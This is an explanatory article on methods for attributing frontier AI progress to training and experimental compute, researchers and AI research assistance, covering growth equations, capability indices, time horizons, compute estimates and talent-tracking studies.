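# How forecasters attribute frontier AI progress to compute, talent and research inputs

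## What it means to attribute AI progress to an input

Attributing AI progress means working out how much of the improvement in AI comes from each input, mainly computing power, researchers and, increasingly, AI systems that help with the research. The frontier (the most capable models at a given date, and the companies that make them) has moved fast while those companies have bought more chips, hired more people and handed more work to AI, so the effects of each input are hard to separate. Economists face the same problem when a country's workforce, schools and machinery all improve at once, and analysts of AI have borrowed most of their methods from the economics of growth.

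### From inputs to capability and back

A developer makes a large language model by running a training program over a huge amount of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model that the developer then releases or puts to use. Other things equal, more training compute produces a more capable model.

Two developers with the same training compute can end up with very different models because one has a better network design or cleaner data. Algorithmic efficiency measures this difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI research might speed itself up, defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. The paper's simplest measure is the compute needed to train a model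 that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading here. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. Better data still counts as efficiency because the term covers anything that reduces the compute needed.

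Efficiency comes from research, which has inputs of its own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, names compute and researcher time as the main ones. Researchers think up changes and judge whether they worked. To do this they need experimental compute, which is used for trial runs and tests that inform the research but do not produce the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Research inference compute is used to run AI models that help with the research, for instance by writing code. Outsiders know almost nothing about how much companies spend on it, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in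 six months.

Researchers, experimental compute and AI assistants produce better algorithms, which combine with training compute to produce capability. Capability brings in revenue, which companies spend on more of every input, creating a feedback loop. A more capable model is also a better research assistant, which creates a shorter loop within the first. Cunningham and colleagues caution that investors betting on future capability pay for much of what AI companies spend, so current revenue covers less of it than the larger loop implies.

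### The two equations

Analysts compress all this into two equations. The capability equation is

C = F(A × T)

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and F is some rising function. The product A × T has a name of its own, effective compute. A company that doubles its efficiency gets the same gain as one that doubles its training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this form with the time horizon as their measure of capability, that is, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

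Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute relies on a strong assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10, while doubling both raises it to 400. Better algorithms then add nothing without more compute, and the gain from doubling both can't be cleanly divided between them. The real dependence on compute is probably weaker, but there is some evidence that better algorithms help more at larger scales. Ho cites experiments in which the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale, and 26 times less at a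 scale thirty times larger.

The idea equation describes where A comes from. Its source is Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who wanted to repair theories in which more researchers meant ever faster growth, something the record of the industrial countries contradicted. In the notation of a later survey, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, it amounts to

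growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, which for AI is a single index combining researchers, experimental compute and research inference compute. The exponent λ (lambda) governs how much progress extra effort adds at a given moment, and it falls below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) governs how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both equal one, then once efficiency has doubled, the same team achieves half its former growth rate, and the company has to double its effort to keep the old pace. Something similar happened in the chip industry, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for four decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s.

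Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this ratio, the return to research, at about one, based on a rough estimate that efficiency and effort have each been tripling every year. If effort stopped growing, efficiency would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute is 0.454, so one percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent, and doubling it lengthens the time horizon by 37 percent. Their estimate comes from only two families of openly available models, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a general constant.

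### Accounting, prediction and comparison

The question "How much does compute matter?" can mean at least three things: how much of past growth compute accounts for (accounting), how much progress would change if the supply of compute changed now (prediction), or why one company or country is ahead of another (comparison). A correct answer to one of these questions can be badly wrong as an answer to another.

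Growth accounting multiplies the growth of each input by its elasticity, so an input that hardly grew gets hardly any credit, even if progress depends heavily on it. For example, an imaginary company's research effort equals the square root of the product of its researcher headcount and its experimental compute. (How the two really combine is a hard empirical question; the square root keeps the arithmetic simple.) Over a year, headcount rises by 2 percent, from 1,000 to 1,020, while experimental compute rises fourfold. Research effort roughly doubles. On the logarithmic scale that growth accountants use to add up contributions, the growth in headcount accounts for 1.4 percent of the increase and the growth in compute accounts for the rest.

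If all 1,020 researchers resigned, research effort would fall to zero, because it is the square root of the number of researchers times experimental compute. Algorithms would immediately stop improving, and capability could rise only if the company bought more training compute. The accounting doesn't reveal this dependence on researchers. It attributes nearly all the progress to chips because the chips were what grew, even though researchers and experimental compute have the same elasticity, one half.

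US economic growth is a real example of this. Income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones splits those two percentage points by source. A rising share of people working in research contributed 0.7 of a point, more schooling 0.5, a better allocation of people and resources 0.3, and a larger fraction of the population in work 0.2. Population growth, which supplies additional researchers, contributed only 0.3. Yet in the model behind these figures, population growth is the source of *all* growth in the long run. People cannot spend an ever larger part of their lives at school, and the share of the workforce doing research cannot pass 100 percent, so those contributions must eventually run out.

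An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues gives an AI example. They use an estimate for OpenAI in which one percent more researchers adds about two thirds of a percent to research effort, twice what one percent more experimental compute adds, and they assume that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. With those numbers, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. Compute, for training and experiments together, therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the growth and staff for one tenth. Staff's share is small even though research effort in this model is more sensitive to the number of researchers than to experimental compute. The split would also change if staff had grown faster, and Cunningham and colleagues report two- to threefold annual growth in total staff at frontier companies between 2023 and 2025.

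Prediction needs elasticities too, but an elasticity describes the effect of a small change. Energy is the standard example of why that matters. In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, David Baqaee puts energy sales at about 2 percent of GDP in normal times. The usual rule multiplies the size of a disruption by that share, so if energy producers became 10 percent less efficient, GDP should fall by 0.2 percent. The rule fails for large disruptions because scarce energy becomes expensive, its share rises, and each further loss reduces GDP by more than the one before. Whether chips or researchers would behave like this depends on how easily one can replace the other.

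Predictions also need to specify a date, because the effect of changing an input varies over time. In the idea equation, a cut in research effort immediately slows algorithmic progress, and the growth rate then moves gradually towards a new long-run value. Jones finds that this adjustment can take decades for whole economies. Whitfill and colleagues argue that half of it would take only months for AI, because the inputs grow much faster.

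Comparing companies or countries is different again, because ideas spread. Any number of people can use an algorithm at the same time, whereas a chip in use in one data centre is unavailable to others. Jones warns against applying his model to individual countries for this reason, since a country like Luxembourg also grows through ideas developed elsewhere. Similarly, an advance that every AI company shares can improve frontier models without explaining why one company is ahead of the others.

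The importance attributed to an input can vary widely within a single dataset, depending on what is being explained. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Algorithmic progress common to all developers raised effective compute 7.5-fold over that period, but it explained only 3 to 10 percent of the differences in score between models, depending on the sample. Training compute explained 32 percent of those differences across the full dataset. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 77 percent of the score of the best early model and 88 percent of the score of the best late one.

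The same paper gives compute's share as both 32 percent and 88 percent, but the two figures describe different things. The 32 percent describes the spread among large and small models, many of them from developers who were not trying to reach the frontier. The 88 percent is for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and relies on an outside estimate of its training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

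### Who asks, and why the inputs are hard to separate

Forecasters want to know how much each input contributes to AI progress because most projections assume that the inputs will keep growing, and one of them might not. Companies need to know so they can divide a budget between chips and people. Governments need to know when they consider limits on chip exports or on visas for foreign researchers. Their question is the hardest because they have to predict a policy's effects and compare them across countries. A visa rule, for example, may slow research at home and speed it up in the country where the researchers go instead, while both countries can still read the same published papers.

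All of them face the same problem, because the inputs have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. If researchers get nine tenths of the weight in research effort and experimental compute gets one tenth, effort also roughly triples every year, and it grows just as fast if the weights are swapped. We therefore can't tell from the historical record which weights are right. But the two sets of weights lead to very different predictions. If half the researchers left, research effort would fall by 46 percent under the first set and by 7 percent under the second.

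Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment process plausibly drives both compute and staff, which would explain why these inputs move together. Capability also affects investment, because a company with a good model can raise more money and buy more chips. This makes attribution harder. When chips and capability rise together, some of the correlation comes from chips improving models and some from good models helping companies raise money for chips.

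Even access to a company's internal data does not settle how much each input contributed to its progress. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview its staff. According to the findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. These findings explain only the change in pace, so training compute may well have supplied a large part of the progress both before and after the change.

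Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He also conceded that AI's contribution to his own company's research is hard to quantify. Analysts would learn most from an event that changes only one input, such as a sudden ban on chip exports, but even such events seldom isolate one input completely.

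## Measuring capability and compute

Analysts need a measure of progress before they can divide it among inputs. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a score, is a poor measure. Models often go from failing most of a benchmark to passing most of it within a year or two, and the benchmark can't measure progress outside that window. Most attributions therefore use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, or the time horizon.

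### How the ECI is fitted

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150 the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

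A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on the same benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to link them all. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any relation later found between the ECI and compute is not built in by the method.

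The data cannot determine the zero or the scale, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test. On their scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now sets the same two models at 130 and 150.

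Percentage differences in ECI scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 is 15 percent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current scale and 46 percent above it on the original one, just as the percentage difference between two temperatures depends on whether they are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, so it has no fixed value when the ECI is the output. Analysts instead ask how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Changing the scale doesn't affect the ratio between two gaps in score, so if the pace of progress doubled on one version, it also doubled on the other.

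Equal gaps on the ECI may not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as going from 85 to 100. The spacing depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

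### Current rates on the index

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The newer trend has held so far. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166.

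Individual scores are much less certain than the trend. Claude Fable 5, the last model in that fit, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals almost half a year of progress, so a two-point gap between frontier models is probably not worth trying to explain.

Rankings also depend on which benchmarks an index includes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167), so any explanation of OpenAI's lead would apply only to the overall score. A similar caveat applies to the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which METR measured on Anthropic's own version of the index, according to The Indian Express.

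### What time horizons add

A time horizon is easier for a newcomer to interpret than an ECI of 150 because it is expressed as human working time, such as two hours of work for a skilled person. To calculate it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on its own. It also averages over very uneven performance. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

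The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon quite well (R² of 0.85), using the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They also found that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year. Starting from a hypothetical model with a capability of 2, the formula gives the following.

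| Year | Capability (original scale) | Time horizon | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 16 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.55 | 2.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 2 | 3.10 | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 | 3.65 | 121 hours | 105 hours |

The capability score in the second column rises by the same amount each year, while the time horizon in the last column, for the same models, grows each year by 7.6 times as many hours as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, the time horizon also rises in a straight line. Anyone who reports "acceleration" therefore has to name the scale, and anyone attributing it to an input has to check first that it isn't merely a consequence of counting in hours.

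Some measures of capability show acceleration even on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. A fourth measure, an index from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easy to train models on because a computer can check the answers.

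The size of the acceleration also depends on how the analyst divides the models. In an earlier analysis of models released since December 2021, Epoch AI split them by date at April 2024 and found a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Splitting models into non-reasoning and reasoning gives a proportionally larger increase, from 6 to 14. Some apparent accelerations may not be real. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data that had none, it gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average.

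### Where the time horizon runs out

To set an upper limit on what a model can do, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and in 2026 it began to run short of them. The task suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

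The horizon estimates may be biased as well as noisy, because the human times are uncertain. METR (2026) expects this uncertainty to inflate the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models, which are near the upper limit of the task suite. One attempted correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. With the horizon doubling every four months, a 30 percent error equals about two months of progress. An error of that size is tolerable for a trend over several years but could badly distort a comparison between two consecutive quarters.

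In November 2026 METR published a larger evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour ceiling applies to the older suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The original trend, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

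A horizon also applies to only one kind of work, a limitation that longer tasks do not remove. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. In the November evaluation, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark implies and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If he is right, an attribution of the METR trend explains progress on well-defined, checkable tasks and may apply only loosely to the work that feeds back into AI research.

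### Estimating training compute

Few companies publish their training compute, so outsiders work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40 percent utilisation. The run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

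A second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. When both methods are possible, forecasters can check one against the other.

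Errors in these terms multiply. An outsider who might be wrong by a factor of 1.5 about the chips, 1.5 about the running time and 1.25 about utilisation could be wrong by a factor of 2.8 overall, which is about eight months of growth in compute at the current rate.

Compute estimates for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, have become weaker since 2024. Epoch AI has much less compute data for these models, especially recent ones. The second method cannot be used without parameter and token counts, and researchers cannot tell from the number of chips a company owns how many it used in one run. Reasoning models are even harder to estimate because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and the training program rewards the successful ones. The six-operations rule leaves out the compute used to generate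 those attempts. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, causes another problem because much of the compute behind the small model's abilities is not part of its own training run. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their compute analysis for this reason.

Random error in compute estimates makes capability look less sensitive to compute than it is, because some of the apparent differences in compute between models are not real and have no effect on capability. Suppose that true compute varies across a sample with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three), and that the estimates carry an independent error half that size. Fitting a straight line then recovers 80 percent of compute's true effect. In a sample of frontier models alone, with half the true spread and the same error, it recovers 50 percent.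 If analysts also miss more of the compute in newer models than in older ones, they understate its growth. Both errors lead the standard method to attribute too much progress to better algorithms.

### Three series for compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought 49 percent more chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch's estimate. Spending therefore seems to account for most of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest, although the rates cover different periods.

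The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If the largest training runs are still growing 5-fold a year, the compute they use doubles every year relative to quarterly chip sales, which can't continue indefinitely. Alternatively, growth in training compute may have slowed since 2024, and a single trend line from 2020 may hide the change.

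Total installed capacity is the sum of past chip sales, less the chips that owners have retired, so it responds late to changes in sales growth. If sales had always grown 6-fold a year and then suddenly slowed to 2.5-fold, installed capacity would still grow almost 4-fold in the first year after the slowdown and almost 3-fold in the second, ignoring retirements. An analyst would therefore date the effect of a supply shock differently depending on which series they used. Newly sold chips also need data centres to run in, and a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build. For individual countries, smuggling and stockpiling make recorded sales an even less reliable measure of usable capacity.

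Neither series measures research compute directly. Installed chips also serve paying customers, and they belong to many companies, most of which are far from the frontier.

### Final runs and experiments

The training runs behind released models may be a small part of a frontier company's research budget. Epoch AI, working from outside OpenAI, estimates that they made up 10 percent of the company's in 2024, but this figure covers only one company and one year. Cunningham and colleagues call the split of research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI assistance one of the biggest unknowns in the field and ask companies to publish it.

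Many attributions nevertheless use training compute to represent all compute, because it has the most data. This distorts measured growth little as long as final training runs keep a constant share of the total. But if a company triples its research compute from 100 units to 300 while the share for final runs falls from 10 percent to 5, training compute rises only 1.5-fold, from 10 units to 15, while experimental compute rises more than 3-fold, from 90 to 285. Someone who sees only the training runs will conclude that compute grew modestly and that better algorithms accounted for most of the progress. If that person then credits the algorithms to clever researchers, the attribution leaves out the experiments those researchers relied on.

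OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.6 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scored 150 that August, a gain that would take more than ten months at the current trend. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Growth accounting based on training compute would therefore attribute more than 100 percent of the gain to algorithms and a negative share to compute. This calculation omits whatever compute OpenAI spent on finding out how to train the smaller model, so it does not show that OpenAI could have made the same advance with fewer chips.

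The same substitution can hide a compute shortage. If a company that uses 10 units of compute for final training runs and 90 for experiments loses half its research compute, it can keep the final runs at 10 units by cutting experiments to 40, a fall of 56 percent. The cut would later slow algorithmic progress, but an analyst who had only the data on training compute would probably look for the cause among the company's researchers.

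## Counting researchers and tracking where they work

Analysts can measure total computing capacity by adding up the rated speeds of chips, but researchers have no comparable rating. To measure research labour, analysts have to count people, add up their pay or weight them by past achievements, and the choice can change the growth rate they use when attributing progress.

### Company headcounts

Total staff is the easiest count to find. Cunningham and colleagues use this count, drawn from Epoch AI's company data, when they report two- to threefold annual growth at frontier companies. Some of that hiring was not for research, because a company with a successful product also needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff. For example, a company's total staff could triple in a year, from 1,000 to 3,000, while its research staff only doubles, from 400 to 800.

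Using total staff in place of researchers could lead an analyst to underestimate the return to research. That return is about one if efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, but about 1.6 if efficiency has tripled and effort has only doubled.

Anyone counting only research staff must decide who qualifies. Experiments depend on the engineers who keep clusters of chips running, though those engineers may never design an experiment themselves. Outsiders can try using the credits that companies publish with their models, but companies follow no common rule about whom to include. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and noted that they included marketing, design and leadership staff.

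Author lists have a similar problem. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution counted 223 authors on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In June 2026, with two more papers, they counted 356. This 60 percent increase in a year doesn't measure growth in DeepSeek's research staff, because the count is cumulative. It keeps people who have left and gains names with every new paper. The "Key Team" of people who appear on all the papers had 31 members both times, but a group defined that way can't grow as papers are added, so its size doesn't measure staff growth either.

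### Pay and citations as weights

A headcount counts a new doctoral student the same as a chief scientist. A wage bill weights each person by pay, on the theory that competing employers pay people roughly what their work is worth. Economists use the same theory to weight labour as a whole. If an organisation divides its budget efficiently between people and equipment, and its output follows the standard textbook production function, the share of the budget spent on pay equals the elasticity of output with respect to labour.

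Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used this result to model several decades of AI research:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is a measure of output, such as published papers, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in computing occupations and A is productivity. Labour gets an exponent of 0.8 because payroll is about 80 percent of the value added by US research and development organisations, compared with 55 percent in the economy as a whole. Labour's share may be far lower at a company that spends most of its research budget on chips.

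L is still a plain headcount. Douglas and Verstyuk defend leaving quality out on the grounds that pay in these occupations has kept a constant premium over average pay since 1970. That may be good enough for the whole computing workforce, but frontier companies employ a very small and unusual part of it. Using those companies' wage bill instead of a headcount would not solve the problem. If rival companies bid for the same 200 researchers until their pay doubles, the wage bill doubles and the amount of research stays the same. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how pay had changed for people of constant ability, which requires a measure of ability.

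Citations, the number of times other papers refer to someone's work, are a common substitute. Between the two editions of the Hoover Institution study, the median DeepSeek author went from 249 citations to 681, while the median member of the Key Team went from about 700 to 1,200. Johnston and Zegart attribute this partly to how quickly the field absorbed DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. An analyst who weighted the company's researchers by citations would conclude that its labour input had jumped, when much of the change came from the success of work they had already done. Using citations to explain research output is circular because citations themselves measure output. Counting only the citations each person had before the work began avoids this, but gives almost no weight to talented newcomers.

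### When a few people do much of the work

A headcount is less useful if a few people produce most of the output. Citations suggest that they do, although citations are a crude guide because everyone listed on a 200-author paper gets the same credit. The 2025 edition of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* puts the Key Team's average at over 1,500 citations, more than twice its median. A gap like this occurs when a few members have very high counts. This concentration may also vary between companies. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reports that the 2025 study found DeepSeek's core team uniformly strong, whereas a few very highly cited individuals stood out at OpenAI.

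Suppose ten of a company's 100 researchers produce half its output. If those ten leave, output halves. If ten of the others leave, it falls by less than 6 percent. Headcount falls by 10 percent in both cases. If the company instead hires another 100 people like the less productive 90, headcount doubles but output rises by only 56 percent. This arithmetic assumes that people's contributions simply add up. In practice, the ten may rely on the others to build their tools and run their experiments, and some of their apparent productivity would then belong to the team.

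### How trackers code a career

For whole countries, analysts usually count authors at a large conference, most often the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The number of people with papers there rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. That is growth of about 39 percent a year for the research field in general, most of which is far from the frontier.

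A conference count also defines the profession much more narrowly than some other sources do. Digital Science, a data firm, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 among NeurIPS authors in 2025. The difference may be partly because students make up 47 percent of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's data and about 30 percent of those in the West, as The Economist reports.

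MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, began tracking where such researchers come from and where they go. In an early version, MacroPolo (2019) graded the research at NeurIPS 2018 as elite or upper-tier, a simple form of quality-weighting. Its Global AI Talent Tracker followed in 2020. A footnote by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, sets out the procedure:

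1. Draw papers at random from those the conference accepted. For NeurIPS 2019, this meant 175 of 1,428.
2. List every author and co-author, which gave 675 people.
3. Look each person up on LinkedIn and on personal or university websites, and record the undergraduate university, the graduate university and the current employer.
4. Treat the country of the undergraduate degree as the person's origin.
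5. Record the country where the person works, and also the country where the employer has its headquarters.

For their follow-up, Sheehan and Zhuang added a rule assigning people with both a company job and a university title to the affiliation they publish under.

Each rule affects the results. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a first degree in California counts as American in origin. Doctoral students count as working where they study. Assigning researchers to their employer's headquarters can matter even more. Kaiming He and his co-authors published ResNet, a network design that most generative models have drawn on, while he worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. A tracker would place him at an American institution if it went by headquarters, but in China if it went by location.

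### The Carnegie study of NeurIPS 2025

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They used AI tools to trace 10,280 authors, 40 percent of everyone with a paper at NeurIPS 2025, and recorded where each one worked the following year. The table shows their results next to the 2019 figures that Sheehan and Zhuang report. Retention is the share of researchers with a first degree from China who work in China.

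| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese retention | 37% | 57% | 69% |

If the samples represent the whole conference, the number of authors working in the United States rose from about 4,400 in 2022 to 8,700 in 2025, while the number in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,500. Attributing American progress requires the American count, which nearly doubled even as the American share fell. The size of that fall is somewhat uncertain because Sheehan and Zhuang give MacroPolo's original figures for 2022 as 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. On that baseline, the American share fell by 8 points rather than 12.

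The study's best-known result is that 30 people with Chinese first degrees work in the United States for every one person with an American first degree who works in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio compares the two groups at one moment, regardless of when people moved, and leaves out Chinese researchers who have returned to China. It therefore doesn't measure how many people moved in each direction in 2025, or how often Chinese researchers in America go home. News reports have described the ratio more loosely, and readers could easily misunderstand both points. IANS, an Indian news agency, wrote of one researcher making "the reverse move" for every 30, and The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes one making the opposite journey.

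Very few people with American degrees work in China. Of the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees, 31 percent, or about 1,830, work outside China. Even if all of them worked in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean that only 61 people with American degrees work in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives at most 14. A few more or fewer such people would have changed the 2022 ratio a great deal, so the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a trend.

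The "net gain" of 2,145 people that Carnegie Endowment researchers report for the United States needs the same care. It equals the roughly 3,500 people who work there minus the 1,369 who took their first degree there, and the moves it reflects took place over many years.

Ma and Yang also report that the share of researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points in three years. This is compatible with rising retention in China because China now trains a much larger share of the world's researchers. Researchers with Chinese first degrees who work abroad fell only from 20 to 18 percent of all authors in the sample, while all researchers working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent.

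Whether the share rose is less certain. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference and found that 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. That would be a small fall from the Paulson Institute's 2022 figure of 38 percent, reported in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The two studies agree closely on retention, which The Economist found had risen from 58 to 68 percent. However, both rely on the same conference, so they share its biases.

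### Staying, returning and never leaving

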